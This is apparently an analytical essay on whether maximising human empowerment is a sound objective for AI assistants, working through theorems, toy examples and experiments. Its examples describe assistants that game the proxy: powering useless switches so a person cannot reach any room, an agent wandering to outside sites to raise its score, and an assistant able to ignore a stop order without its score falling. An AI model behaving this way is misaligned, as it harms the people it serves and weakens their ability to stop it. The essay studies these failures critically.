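The theorem's proof doesn't use the remark, so the bound still holds. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of its four authors with the 2024 paper, proves the equality in its correct form, for the maximum. But an assistant trained on effective empowerment isn't optimizing that maximum. It could raise Ann's score from 1.36 to 2 bits by getting her to press the buttons equally often, without opening any new futures to her.

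### Someone who cares about two states

The lower bound applies to an average, which can be high even when a particular person gets nothing. For example, Ann might care about only two of the 1,024 states in a world. A panel that lets her reach any of the other 1,022 gives her almost 10 bits of empowerment, while a panel that lets her reach only the two she cares about gives her 1 bit.

For people with rewards drawn as the theorem assumes, the first panel is the better one by a wide margin: the best of 1,022 states is worth about five times as much, on average, as the best of two. An assistant that installs it is right about those people and useless to Ann. (A rare fault that lands her in one of the missing states would keep every state reachable, and the numbers would hardly change.)

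The theorem's average includes almost no people like Ann. When someone divides a budget uniformly at random among 1,024 states, their favorite gets about 0.7% of it. The chance that any two states together get at least half of the budget is below one in $10^{290}$. Real people are indifferent to most differences between states, so the uniform assumption does not describe them. Myers and colleagues note that the argument works for other distributions of reward if the objective is corrected to favor states that people are more likely to want. That correction is a guess about people's goals, which the objective was meant to avoid.

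They acknowledge the problem for individuals when they discuss risks. Having a child limits where a family can travel on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that therefore makes it harder for families to have children.

The bound also allows empowerment to rise a lot without any increase in reward. If people with $\beta = 10$ collect an average reward of 0.5, their effective empowerment could rise from zero to 4.9 bits before the floor on reward reached 0.5. With $\beta = 100$, it could rise to almost 490 bits. Reward could even fall as empowerment rose, as long as it stayed above the floor.

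### The best place to start against an adversary

Eysenbach and colleagues studied a related problem, in which an agent prepares for a task before it is told what the task is. The agent learns a set of skills, each a policy it can use later, chosen to maximize the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits. This is the same maximization as in empowerment, with skills in place of actions.

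Skills learned by maximizing information are not enough for every task. For any reward that depends on states, some best policy lies at a corner of the region of achievable forecasts, and every corner is best for some reward. A world with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions can have up to $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, but maximizing information picks out at most $|S|$ distinct skills, unless more corners happen to be equally far from the average. With 1,024 states and four actions, that is at most 1,024 skills for up to about $10^{616}$ corners. An agent that could only choose among its skills would fall short of the best policy on many rewards.

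Their positive result is that the average state distribution of the information-maximizing skills is the best starting point against an adversary. The adversary sees the agent's starting distribution over states and picks the reward that will be hardest to adapt to. The agent is penalized for the reward it misses and for how far it moves from its starting distribution. Since the adversary can make the reward as large as it likes, the agent has to move all the way to the new optimum, which in the worst case is the farthest corner of the set of achievable state distributions. The average distribution is the best start because it minimizes the distance to the farthest corner.

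This result proves optimality, but it supports empowerment as an objective for an assistant less than it seems to. The worst-case cost equals the maximum information. An assistant that enlarged the region would raise that cost, because there would be better alternatives farther away. The theorem identifies the best start in a given world and doesn't show that a larger region is better for anyone. It also assumes that the agent adapts in one exact step, directly in the space of state distributions, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a somewhat unrealistic model of learning.

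### Newer bounds

Ji and colleagues prove a lower bound on reward that requires neither a long horizon nor a Boltzmann-rational person. In a world with finitely many states, an agent with a set of skills learns its reward and picks the best skill. Each state's reward is drawn independently at random, with no state favored in advance. The agent's average reward is then at least about half the mutual information, in nats, between skills and future states. Because the agent is choosing among its own skills, the result applies to people only if an assistant's help works like a set of options from which a person can choose well.

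Ji and colleagues stress that this floor does not rank situations. A perfect two-color panel gives Ann 1 bit of empowerment, while a three-color panel that shows one of the wrong colors 15% of the time gives her 0.83 bits. If her tastes for the colors are independent draws from the same bell curve, the best button is worth 0.66 standard deviations to her on average on the faulty panel and 0.56 on the perfect one. Maximizing empowerment would therefore give her the two-color panel, even though the three-color panel is better for her on average.

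There is no such floor when states vary continuously. Ji and colleagues construct worlds with any number of skills that an observer can tell apart but that all lead to nearly the same place. A dimmer with a million settings would be an example if an instrument could distinguish them and Ann's eyes could not. As the number of skills grows, information grows without limit, but any reward that changes smoothly with the state stays almost the same whichever skill she picks. They get a similar result for finitely many states when rewards favor some states over others, as Ann's do among the 1,024.

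*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) reports some experimental results that fit this pattern. It compared the effective empowerment of AI systems that act by writing text commands with how well they did. In two small puzzle worlds with randomly chosen goals, the two measures rose and fell together, as one might hope from a theorem about averages over goals. On copies of real websites, with specific tasks, they agreed closely on three of the four kinds of site. On the fourth, a shopping site, systems with higher empowerment did no better. One model, Qwen, scored high on empowerment but did badly on the forum tasks, because in 40% of its attempts it went to outside websites, which changed what it saw but did not help with the task.

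The implication from reward to information has stronger support. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if people can reliably attain many different goals, their empowerment must be high, because their success would show an observer which goal they had. By their inequality, someone with 1 bit of empowerment and 1,024 mutually exclusive possible goals can succeed at most about one time in six, averaged over those goals. Having 10 bits is compatible with succeeding every time or never.

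## Is a goal hidden in the choice of states, actions and horizon?

Every theorem in the last section starts from a list of states, a list of actions and a time horizon. Whoever builds an assistant has to choose these by deciding what counts as a different outcome, what counts as something Ann can do, and how far ahead to look. Empowerment depends on all three choices. If they reflect a view about what matters to people, the objective contains a goal that nobody wrote down.

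### A clean room and ten objects

Suppose Ann can either tidy her living room this afternoon or leave it alone. If a designer describes the room as either clean or dirty, Ann can reach two states, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

Another designer also records the positions of ten objects, such as an armchair and a lamp. The room is five meters square, and this designer divides the floor into 100 squares of half a meter. If Ann can put each object in any square, wherever the others are, her empowerment is

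$$\log_2(2 \times 100^{10}) = 1 + 10\log_2 100 \approx 67.4 \text{ bits}$$

With squares of five centimeters, it is about 133.9 bits. Ann can do exactly what she could do before.

The description matters when an assistant has to choose. Suppose Ann can't clean her room because her vacuum cleaner has broken, and can't move her armchair because it has jammed. The assistant has time to fix only one of them. Under the coarse description, fixing the vacuum cleaner is worth 1 bit and fixing the armchair is worth nothing. Under the finer one, fixing the vacuum cleaner is still worth 1 bit, but fixing the armchair is worth 6.6. Neither designer has said anything about what Ann wants, but their assistants make different repairs because listing two states as different gives value to the difference.

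Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the general point that human goals are few and coarse compared with the environments in which people pursue them. People care whether a room is clean and don't care where each dust particle lies. (They also construct an extreme case, in which an assistant prefers to give a person a board of useless switches.)

Recording everything in the state doesn't avoid the choice, because it can make empowerment the same in different places. The agent in the grid maze left the corner because its 25 sequences of two moves end in fewer cells there than on the open floor. If the state also includes every footprint and every scuff on the walls, with its age, each of the 25 sequences leaves a different trace wherever the agent stands. Its empowerment is then $\log_2 25 \approx 4.64$ bits both in the corner and in the open, so it has no reason to move. In any world without randomness,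 a description fine enough to tell all the action sequences apart gives the same score to every place with the same number of available actions.

So empowerment is informative only because the description leaves things out. Choosing what to leave out is easy in a maze, where everyone agrees that position matters and scuff marks don't. In a home or a workplace, a designer would probably have a neural network learn the description from data, and the training would determine which differences it keeps. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a different score that also relies on a world model, and lists the model's level of detail among the things that could go wrong. Heitzig and Potham worry that developers could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model, and so with wishful thinking about how much power people have.

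### What Ann sees and what is there

The designer also has to decide where the channel ends. If it ends at the agent's own sensor, as in the 2005 definition, the agent can score highly by controlling only what it sees. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives the example of a text-only world in which an agent types commands and reads the replies. If the command "echo" repeats whatever follows it, and there are 64 symbols to choose from, then a hundred symbols typed after the command carry 600 bits back to the agent. That is nearly the most that so many keystrokes could carry, yet nothing else in the world has changed. Similarly, if a robot has ten joints with four positions each and can see them only in a mirror, standing in front of the mirror adds 20 bits.

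An assistant that maximized this quantity for Ann could do very well by giving her a toy that repeats her words.

The usual remedy is to measure influence on the state of the world. This deals with the mirror, because the robot's joints are part of the state whether or not it can see them. It works less well for the echo, because the text on a screen is also part of the world. The 600 bits disappear only if the designer leaves the screen out of the description, and then a novel that Ann writes on that screen isn't counted either.

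The change also has a drawback. Ann's senses can't register differences in the dust, so a measure that ends there ignores them. Once the measure ends at the state of the world, it includes those differences unless somebody excludes them.

The designer must also choose whose state to measure. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained an assistant to increase the variety of states another agent, the "leader", could reach. The state included both agents' positions, so an assistant that maximized the variety of the whole state would have gained from its own movement. To prevent this, they held the assistant's actions fixed when they measured the variety.

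### How far ahead to look

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran their first tests in a small grid. In one layout, an apple lies at the closed end of a hallway, and the leader can get it without help as long as the assistant stays out of the way. The assistant has no information about the apple. Its reward is either the number of cells the leader could reach in $n$ moves or the entropy of the leader's position after $n$ moves.

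When the horizon was long, an assistant that gave weight to later rewards kept its distance, and the leader got the apple. When the horizon was short, the same kind of assistant blocked the entrance to the hallway. A narrow dead end offers few next moves, so by the short-horizon measure the assistant was keeping the leader out of a bad place. The long horizon probably helps because the leader can reach the whole grid in twelve moves, so blocking the hallway reduces the number of cells it can reach.

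In a second layout, the assistant had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the leader, and again it did so only at longer horizons. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that a long enough horizon and enough patience prevent the failure.

The method of Du and colleagues, which Franzmeyer and colleagues ran for comparison, did not follow this rule. Tested at horizons from 1 to 12 moves, it opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 moves and left the hallway free only at 1 and 2, so it did both only at 2. The horizon may not be the whole explanation, since Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that this method's score mixes the two agents' empowerment. The results were the same on all ten runs of each setting, but they come from two tiny layouts.

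In both cases, the experimenters knew which horizon was right because they judged each setting by whether the leader ate the apple, though the apple wasn't in the assistant's reward. Anyone who tunes it until the assistant seems helpful is also using a goal to choose the horizon. In a home, where people want many things over different periods, there may be no single horizon that works. A degree in medicine, for example, narrows Ann's options for several years and widens them afterward, so an assistant that looks one year ahead would count it as a loss.

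Turner and colleagues object that the horizon in the empowerment formula is arbitrary and takes no account of how patient the agent is. In their example, the score alternates between odd and even horizons. The same happens with a courier who goes to one of four villages each morning and returns to the depot each evening. If each step is half a day, her empowerment at the depot in the morning is 2 bits at every odd horizon and 0 at every even one. If a landslide cut off three of the villages, an assistant using an even horizon would register no loss.

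Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the remedy that Turner and colleagues suggested and count whole sequences of states, which gives the courier 2 bits for each day in the period. But the total can then grow with the length of the period, and frequent choices outweigh rare ones. A lamp that Ann can switch on or off every minute adds 60 bits over an hour, while a choice among 1,024 careers that she has to make now, and only once, adds 10.

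### Sequences nobody would find

The formula's maximum includes ways of acting that no person could discover, as in Cannell's cryptocurrency example. The key to a large wallet is typically a 256-digit binary number, which anyone can type as 64 characters. Suppose the state records only whether Ann is rich. Typing the right key makes her rich and typing anything else doesn't, so she can reach two states and her empowerment is 1 bit, even though her chance of guessing the key is about one in $10^{77}$.

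This also means the assistant has no reason to make her rich. If it gave her a button that transferred the money, she would still have two reachable states and 1 bit of empowerment.

Turner and colleagues found the same weakness in POWER, their own measure. Someone who buys a lottery ticket could have picked the winning number, but it seems wrong to say they had the power to win. The paper's formal example has two branches and 10^(10^10) actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. Empowerment is higher on the right, at 1.58 bits against 1. So is POWER, since the best of three random rewards between 0 and 1 averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3. But an agent that learns by trial and error will never discover the two special actions. For that agent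 the right branch is worth 1/2, against 2/3 for the left, so it should go left.

They repair the measure by replacing the best possible policy for each reward function with the best policy the agent knows about. This is sensible, but it brings goals back in. To say which actions Ann could find, the designer has to ask what she would do to get various things she might want. Effective empowerment avoids the question by using what Ann actually does, which already reflects her goals.

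Cannell expects that practical approximations may ease the problem. They may, but each one leaves out different actions. An estimator that tries random keystrokes will rightly leave out typing the key to the wallet, but it will also leave out playing a sonata, so it would underestimate what Ann can do at a piano.

Interfaces show the same conflict between what is possible and what is usable. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, warns against using formal empowerment as a target. Its example is a remote control for the universe, a larger version of Ann's unlabeled panel. A commenter adds that a piano empowers a composer in a way that a programming language for sound waves does not, although the language can produce any sound. Measured in bits, however, the language offers far more choice. At ten notes a second, one at a time, a piano's 88 keys carry about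 65 bits per second of music. A second of sound at compact-disc quality, specified sample by sample, carries about 700,000 bits for one channel. Most of the differences would be inaudible, and hardly anyone could write a tune sample by sample.

The list of actions also has to identify who is acting. Cannell points out that the formula treats the agent as something outside the world that can always send any signal into it, but agents are part of the world and can be unplugged. He concludes that a system needs a learned concept of an agent's physical influence, which it can't get by watching one fixed output. For Ann, the designer would have to decide whether an order that a program sends from her account is her action. If it is, the assistant can raise her score by letting the program act for her. The designer also has to decide whether telling the assistant to stop is on the list, and whether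 a stopped assistant is a different state from a running one. Unless both are true, the assistant can ignore her order to stop without lowering her score.

### Counting the options on a menu

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to measure how much freedom a set of options gives a person. Some wanted a measure that didn't depend on the person's preferences, since a person can be free to do things they don't care to do. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions for ranking menus:

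- Any two menus with a single option give the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- A menu with two different options gives more freedom than either option alone.
- If someone adds the same new option to two menus, the ranking of the two menus stays the same.

They proved that the only consistent ranking that meets all three conditions is by number of options. The menus {a} and {c} tie, so {a, b} and {c, b}, which add b to each, also tie. In the same way, {b} and {d} tie, so {b, c} and {d, c} tie. All pairs therefore tie, and the argument extends to larger menus of equal size. A second option always adds freedom, so by the third condition every larger menu ranks above every smaller one.

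When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach within the horizon, so it ranks situations by that number. Pattanaik and Xu's conditions are the assumptions behind this ranking.

Pattanaik and Xu saw a difficulty with the third condition. A menu with only a train ties with a menu with only a blue car. Under the third condition, they still tie when a red car is added to both, so a choice between a train and a red car gives the same freedom as a choice between a blue car and a red one. Most people would say that the first choice offers more. As in the armchair example, the count doesn't reflect this because it includes no information about which differences matter.

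Amartya Sen, whose work on people's capabilities also inspired Heitzig and Potham, argued that nobody can judge how much freedom a set of options gives a person without considering what she values. He thought it would be odd to say that someone who must choose among three options she finds dreadful has as much freedom as someone who chooses among three she finds excellent. A defender of measures that ignore values can answer that this confuses freedom with welfare. That answer has some force for a theory of freedom, but it is less helpful to the designer of an assistant, who wants the freedom to be good for Ann.

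David Kreps had approached menus from the other side in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He asked why someone might want to keep their options open, and answered that they don't yet know what they will want. He assumed that a larger menu is never worse. He also assumed that if some extra options add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu grows. Anyone whose ranking of menus meets these conditions behaves as if they had a list of possible future selves, each of whom will choose the best option available. The value of a menu $A$ is then

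$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \max_{x \in A} U(x, s)$$

where $s$ runs over the future selves and $U(x,s)$ is how much self $s$ likes option $x$.

Counting options meets Kreps's conditions, so it also has a list of future selves. In the simplest list, each option has its own self, who gets 1 from that option and 0 from every other. A menu with four options satisfies four selves, so $V(A) = 4$. Ranking menus by size is therefore equivalent to expecting to want exactly one option, with every option equally likely, and being indifferent among the rest.

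Under the finer description of the living room, there are $2 \times 100^{10}$ possible future Anns. One of them wants the lamp in a particular square and every other object exactly in place, and gets nothing if the lamp is one square to the left. Kreps's theorem doesn't single out this list of future selves, and other lists would produce the same ranking. But each of these lists must include, for every arrangement, a self who prefers that arrangement to all the others. Otherwise, adding that arrangement to a menu of all the rest would not have improved the menu.

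An objective that counts trivial differences has a strange distribution over goals, determined by how the states are described. When the world is random, empowerment matches a count less closely. Even then, the theorems that connect empowerment to reward assume that people's rewards favor no state in advance, so the list of states again determines what people might want.

One can instead choose the goals openly. Pattanaik and Xu did this in later work, judging a menu by the options that a reasonable person might prefer. Heitzig and Potham score people's power over a stated set of possible goals. When each outcome is a goal and a person can bring about any of $k$ outcomes for certain, the score is $\log_2 k$, the same as empowerment. They require only that every state belong to at least one goal, which they call "a very weak form of goal-agnosticism". In an earlier version of the proposal,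 *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the set of goals should be wide enough to cover every possible course of events.

### A weaker commitment

Defenders of empowerment are right that spreading weight over many goals commits a designer to much less than a single reward function does. If a designer specifies a single goal and gets it wrong, the assistant has no reason to help with the right one. With weight spread over a thousand goals that include Ann's, the assistant has some reason to help her, and a moderate error in the weights changes its choice only when two options score about the same.

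Sometimes the weights don't matter. If one situation lets Ann do everything that another does, and more, then every future self in Kreps's sum is at least as well off in it. The larger set of options is therefore at least as good under any distribution over goals, provided that choosing takes Ann no time or effort and she makes no mistakes. Du and colleagues' robot opened two doors and closed none, so helping required no assumption about what the person wanted. The same is true of opening the door for Franzmeyer and colleagues' leader.

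The weights start to matter when an assistant gives up one set of options for another. Blocking the hallway was such a trade, and so is fixing the armchair when there is no time to fix the vacuum cleaner too. An assistant with limited time or money makes these trades constantly, and its description of the states determines how much weight each option gets.

Some evidence suggests that a crude spread of goals can be good enough. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes a method that rewards an agent for its task and penalizes it for changing its ability to pursue a range of other goals, in order to prevent damage that the task reward does not cover. In small grid worlds, the method produced careful and effective behavior even when the other goals were random and so carried no information about what the designers wanted. This supports the idea that keeping many goals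 within reach tends to protect the one that matters. However, the agents still had a task that someone had specified, and the penalty discouraged them from changing their abilities in either direction, whereas an agent with an empowerment objective tries to increase its empowerment as much as it can.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to move between the two kinds of assistant. Their score adds up a person's chances of reaching each possible goal, and a designer could give the goals weights that change as the assistant learns about the person. An assistant that never updates its weights only empowers the person. One that updates them quickly becomes an ordinary assistant that infers what the person wants, and it may infer the wrong goal. An assistant can therefore be more or less goal-agnostic, depending on how quickly it updates. Empowerment is close to never updating, and it gives a weight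 to every state that somebody chose to list.

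## Can measured empowerment be high when people can attain nothing?

An assistant that gives weight to every state on its list can get a high score from states that nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the arrangement with the most empowerment can leave a person unable to reach any of their goals. They also describe an interface on which every command gives the wrong result, although the person's actions carry as much information as before.

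Both examples come from a preprint whose main theorem is that reliable attainment implies high empowerment. The proof has three steps, and the converse of each can fail.

### Guessing what Ann wanted

Suppose Ann wants one of the four colors on her panel, and Ben, outside the room, doesn't know which. If every color is equally likely, he has 2 bits of uncertainty about her goal. Then he sees the lamp. The average amount of uncertainty that goes away is the goal revelation, which is how much the course of events tells an observer about which goal the person was pursuing:

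$$I(G;\xi \mid s) = H(G \mid s) - H(G \mid \xi, s)$$

Here $G$ is the goal, $s$ is the current state, and $\xi$ is the trajectory, the sequence of states over a fixed number of steps. With $N$ equally likely goals, revelation can't exceed $\log_2 N$, because that is the initial uncertainty about the goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues place revelation between attainment and empowerment:

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

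$B(s)$ is a floor computed from how often the person would attain each goal. $I(A \to \xi \mid s)$ is the information the person's actual behavior carries into the trajectory, and $\mathfrak{E}(s)$ is empowerment.

The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over every way of acting, including the way Ann actually acts. Her behavior therefore can't carry more information than that maximum.

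The middle inequality holds because Ann's goal affects the world only through her actions, so Ben can't get more information about her goal from the lamp than her actions put into it. This is a standard result in information theory for a single press, but the proof takes more care with several presses because Ann sees the lamp and reacts to it, so her actions also carry information about what the lamp did.

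*Finite State Channels With Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback* (Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith, 2009) gives a simple example of how this misleads. In Ann's terms, suppose the lamp shows red or green at random each minute, and she presses the color she has just seen. After an hour, her presses match the lamp's colors one minute late. The mutual information between the two records is 59 bits, although her buttons do nothing.

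The information theorist James Massey dealt with this in 1990 by counting information in one direction only:

$$I(A \to \xi \mid s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1})$$

This "directed information" adds up, over all steps, how much Ann's actions so far help predict the next state beyond what the earlier states do. It is zero for the random lamp. Massey showed that in a channel with feedback, the outputs can't carry more information about the sender's message than this sum. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat Ann's goal as the message.

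The first inequality, which puts a floor under revelation, uses Fano's inequality, a result from the 1950s about how much uncertainty can remain when someone's guesses are usually right. Ben follows a simple rule: if the lamp is blue, he guesses that Ann wanted blue. This guess is right whenever she gets what she wants. If she succeeds with probability $p$, averaged over the $N$ goals, Ben is right at least that often. He may still be unsure whether his guess is right, which is worth at most $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. When it is wrong, he may also be unsure which of the other $N-1$ goals she had. Subtracting both from the original uncertainty gives the floor:

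$$B = \log_2 N - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(N-1)$$

If Ann gets the color she wants nine times in ten, Ben must learn at least 1.37 of the 2 bits. If she gets it one time in four, as she would by chance, the minimum is 0, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues keep it at 0 for any lower success rate. The argument holds only if the goals exclude one another and nobody has reached any of them at the start.

The floor rises with Heitzig and Potham's individual power, but individual power is not itself a lower bound on empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that in a one-step world with a perfectly rational person, the simplest version of individual power is at least as high as empowerment. On the two-button panel that shows the wrong color one time in ten, that version is 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.53 bits. The floor there is also 0.53 bits, so all four quantities in the chain are equal, and empowerment is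 exactly as high as Ann's success requires.

They are rarely so close. Here are three versions of the four-color panel, with the values in bits:

| Labels on the buttons | Ann gets her color | Floor | Goal revelation | Information her presses carry | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Missing | 25% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Each names another color | 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

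Without labels, Ann's presses are unrelated to her goal, so Ben learns nothing about it. With wrong labels, Ben can work out her goal every time, but she never reaches it.

### Seven switches and four doors

Ann's actual presses carry information on all three panels. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' most extreme example, even her actual actions carry none. In everyday terms, Ann stands in a hall with four doors. Each leads to a room that locks behind her, and she wants to be in one of the rooms. On the wall is a board with seven switches, and nobody cares how they are set. The assistant can power either the doors or the switches, but not both, and Ann has three steps.

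If the assistant powers the switches, Ann has eight distinct options at each step, because she can flip one of the seven switches or wait. Pushing on a dead door has the same effect as waiting. Over three steps, she can produce $8 \times 8 \times 8 = 512$ different sequences of events, so her empowerment is $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits.

If it powers the doors instead, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall the whole time. That makes thirteen possible sequences of events, so her empowerment is $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits.

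An assistant that maximizes Ann's empowerment will therefore power the switches, and she can't get into any room. Whichever room she wants, she pushes on a door and nothing happens, so goal revelation is also 0. When the doors work, she always reaches her room and goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals.

The gap can be much larger. With $N$ rooms, $m$ switches and $T$ steps, empowerment is $T\log_2(m+1)$ with the switches on and $\log_2(NT+1)$ with the doors on. It is higher with the switches on whenever there are more switches than rooms. With four rooms, twenty switches and sixty steps, the scores are about 264 bits and 7.9 bits.

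Part of this comes from counting the whole sequence of states, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues chose because it gives empowerment the most generous reading. The original definition counts only the final state. By that count, Ann can leave the board in 64 different settings after three steps, which is 6 bits. With the doors on, she can end up in one of five places, which is 2.32 bits. The switches still give her more empowerment than the doors, and the gap still grows with the number of switches, but it stops growing with time once she can reach every setting of the board.

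Ann might use the switches to signal, for example by flipping the third one when she wants the third room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that this could raise revelation to 2 bits at most, far below the 9 bits the board offers. Signaling would help her only if the assistant read the signal and opened the door, in which case it would be inferring her goal.

Effective empowerment, which counts the information that Ann's real behavior carries, does better here. As long as she keeps pushing on her door, her behavior carries 0 bits with the switches on and 2 bits with the doors on, so an assistant that maximized effective empowerment would power the doors. But if she gave up and started flipping switches at random to pass the time, her behavior could carry the full 9 bits, and the assistant would have a reason to keep her in the hall.

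Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate these two cases in a formula for the distance between empowerment and revelation:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) - I(G;\xi \mid s) = \big(\mathfrak{E}(s) - I(A\to\xi \mid s)\big) + I(A\to\xi \mid G, s)$$

The bracketed quantity is influence that Ann has but doesn't use, such as her influence over the board while she is pushing on the door. The last term is influence that she uses for no goal, such as idle flipping. If a person always acts the same way when pursuing a given goal, the last term is zero and their behavior carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, where $N$ is the number of goals. With four goals, that is at most 2 bits, however much influence the assistant provides.

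### When every command gives the wrong result

The panel with wrong labels is a version of another result in the preprint. In its numerical example, Ann has two possible goals, red and green. A press gives the color on the label nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the lamp dark, so she gets what she wants 90% of the time. Ben learns her goal when he sees a color and learns nothing when the lamp is dark, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

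Now someone swaps the wires, so that the red button lights the green lamp. Ben sees green nine times in ten when Ann wants red. He still learns her goal whenever the lamp lights, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. Empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits. Ann's success rate falls from 90% to 0, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

Mutual information depends on whether different goals lead to different results, not on which result belongs to which goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that no formula based on revelation alone, or on anything else that stays the same when results are swapped between goals, can guarantee that people attain anything.

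Interface designers had already run into the one-step version of this problem. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train interfaces, such as one that controls a prosthetic limb, without knowing the user's goal. They considered maximizing the information that the user's commands give about the next state. But if someone shuffles the keys of a QWERTY keyboard, each key still produces its own character, so this information stays the same even though typing becomes much harder.

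To fix this, they added a term for how consistently the user responds to each situation. They assumed that people give noisier commands on a confusing interface because they hesitate, guess or try several keys. With both terms, the objective becomes the mutual information between the command and the pair of states before and after it. The consistency term would not work alone, because an interface that frustrated users into always giving the same command would score well.

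Reddy and colleagues tested it on twelve people who moved a cursor with a mouse whose movements the interface rotated by an unknown angle. The system tried different angles and tracked which ones gave the highest information. In under half an hour it found angles that let people reach their targets much more directly than random ones did. It tended to settle on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which makes the cursor move the opposite way from the hand. They explain that people find a full reversal easy to understand and undo. So the extra term steered the system away from angles that confused people, but it did not distinguish a normal mouse from a reversed one.

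The participants coped with the backwards mouse because they could learn. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' result assumes that Ann keeps pressing the button labeled red when she wants red. In practice, she would see green after the first press and use the other button next time, and her success rate would return to 90%. A swap does little lasting harm when people use an interface every day and it stays the same. It does much more when people choose only once, when the result arrives years later, or when the connections between buttons and results keep changing. If a website files Ann's choice of pension fund under the wrong name, she may not find out until she retires.

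### Random worlds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed the hall and swapped-wires examples to make the measures disagree. They also ran a simulation to compare the measures in worlds that weren't designed to produce disagreement.

They generated 1,000 random worlds with 50 states each. In every state, a person has eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. The outcomes are also the person's five possible goals. The person knows the probabilities and takes a single action, the one most likely to produce the outcome they want. On average they succeed about 47% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

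The chain held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Most of what an observer failed to learn about the goal was due to randomness in the outcomes. Different goals called for the same action in about a third of the states, but this accounted for only a little of what the observer missed.

An assistant, however, has to compare states. If it could place the person in any of the 50, its choice would often depend on which measure it used. Empowerment and revelation had the same best state in 57.8% of the worlds, and revelation and the floor did in 41.8%. The floor rises with the person's average rate of success, so the state with the highest floor is the one where they succeed most often.

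This agreement is better than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they describe it as about as good as a coin flip, because two measures that picked at random among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. Empowerment and revelation also ranked two random states from the same world in the same order about 88% of the time, and empowerment and the floor did so about 79% of the time. When two measures disagreed about the best state, the difference was often small. The state with the highest floor was in the top tenth for revelation in 88% of the worlds.

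For an assistant that maximizes empowerment, the relevant comparison is the reverse one, how well people do in the state with the most empowerment. The figures on best states don't measure this directly, but the agreement on order suggests that people would usually do fairly well, and sometimes noticeably worse than they could.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues emphasize that this setting favors agreement because it leaves out both of the failures they constructed. Every outcome is one of the person's goals, so the world contains nothing like the seven switches. The person also knows which action leads to which outcome, so there is nothing like the swapped wires. Putting either failure back can reduce the corresponding agreement to zero.

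Even without them, agreement fell as the worlds grew. Empowerment and revelation ordered about 93% of pairs the same way in worlds with three outcomes and four actions, and about 85% in worlds with eight outcomes and twelve actions. A home has far more than eight outcomes but is also far less random than these worlds, so it is hard to say whether the trend would continue.

### Whose goals the reward theorem counts

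The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* guarantees people a certain average reward when their effective empowerment is high. Ann can have 9 bits of empowerment and attain nothing without contradicting it, partly because the theorem concerns the information people's actual behavior carries, which is 0 while she pushes on a dead door. Even if she used all 9 bits, the hall would not be a counterexample, because the theorem averages over a different set of people.

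The theorem assumes that people's rewards are spread uniformly over all states. Ann could be in any of five places in the hall, and the board has 128 settings, which makes 640 states, each of them some person's favorite. Some people, for example, most want the second and fifth switches up and the rest down. The assistant is right to power the switches for this population, because they can then reach any of 64 settings in three steps, and the best of 64 states is worth about twice as much, on average, as the best of the five they could reach through the doors.

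Hardly anyone in this population cares which room they are in. Each of the five rooms has 128 of the 640 states, one for each setting of the board. When someone divides a budget of reward at random over all 640 states, each room gets close to a fifth of it. The differences between rooms, which are all that matter to Ann, are therefore small.

So the two results differ in what they assume about people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that people have a few broad goals, which is much closer to the truth for most of what people want from a household robot.

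Assuming a few broad goals can leave out what a person wants, though. If the designer's list of candidate goals contains only the four rooms, and Ann is a lighting designer who wanted to work on the board, an assistant that maximizes attainment will shut off the switches and open doors she doesn't need. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that all their numbers depend on the list and that they did not consider goals outside it. The hall counts as a failure only if someone judges the switches useless, a judgment that calculating empowerment does not require.

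### From constructed worlds to real ones

A constructed example can disprove a guarantee, but it can't show how often things go wrong. Two features of the hall produce the failure.

Like Ann's living room, the hall contains plenty of detail that she can control but that doesn't matter to her goals. The assistant must also choose between giving her control of that detail and giving her what she wants, as with the armchair and the vacuum cleaner. If it could power both the doors and the switches, it would, and Ann would reach her room. The failure therefore happens only when something is scarce, such as money, working time or space on a screen.

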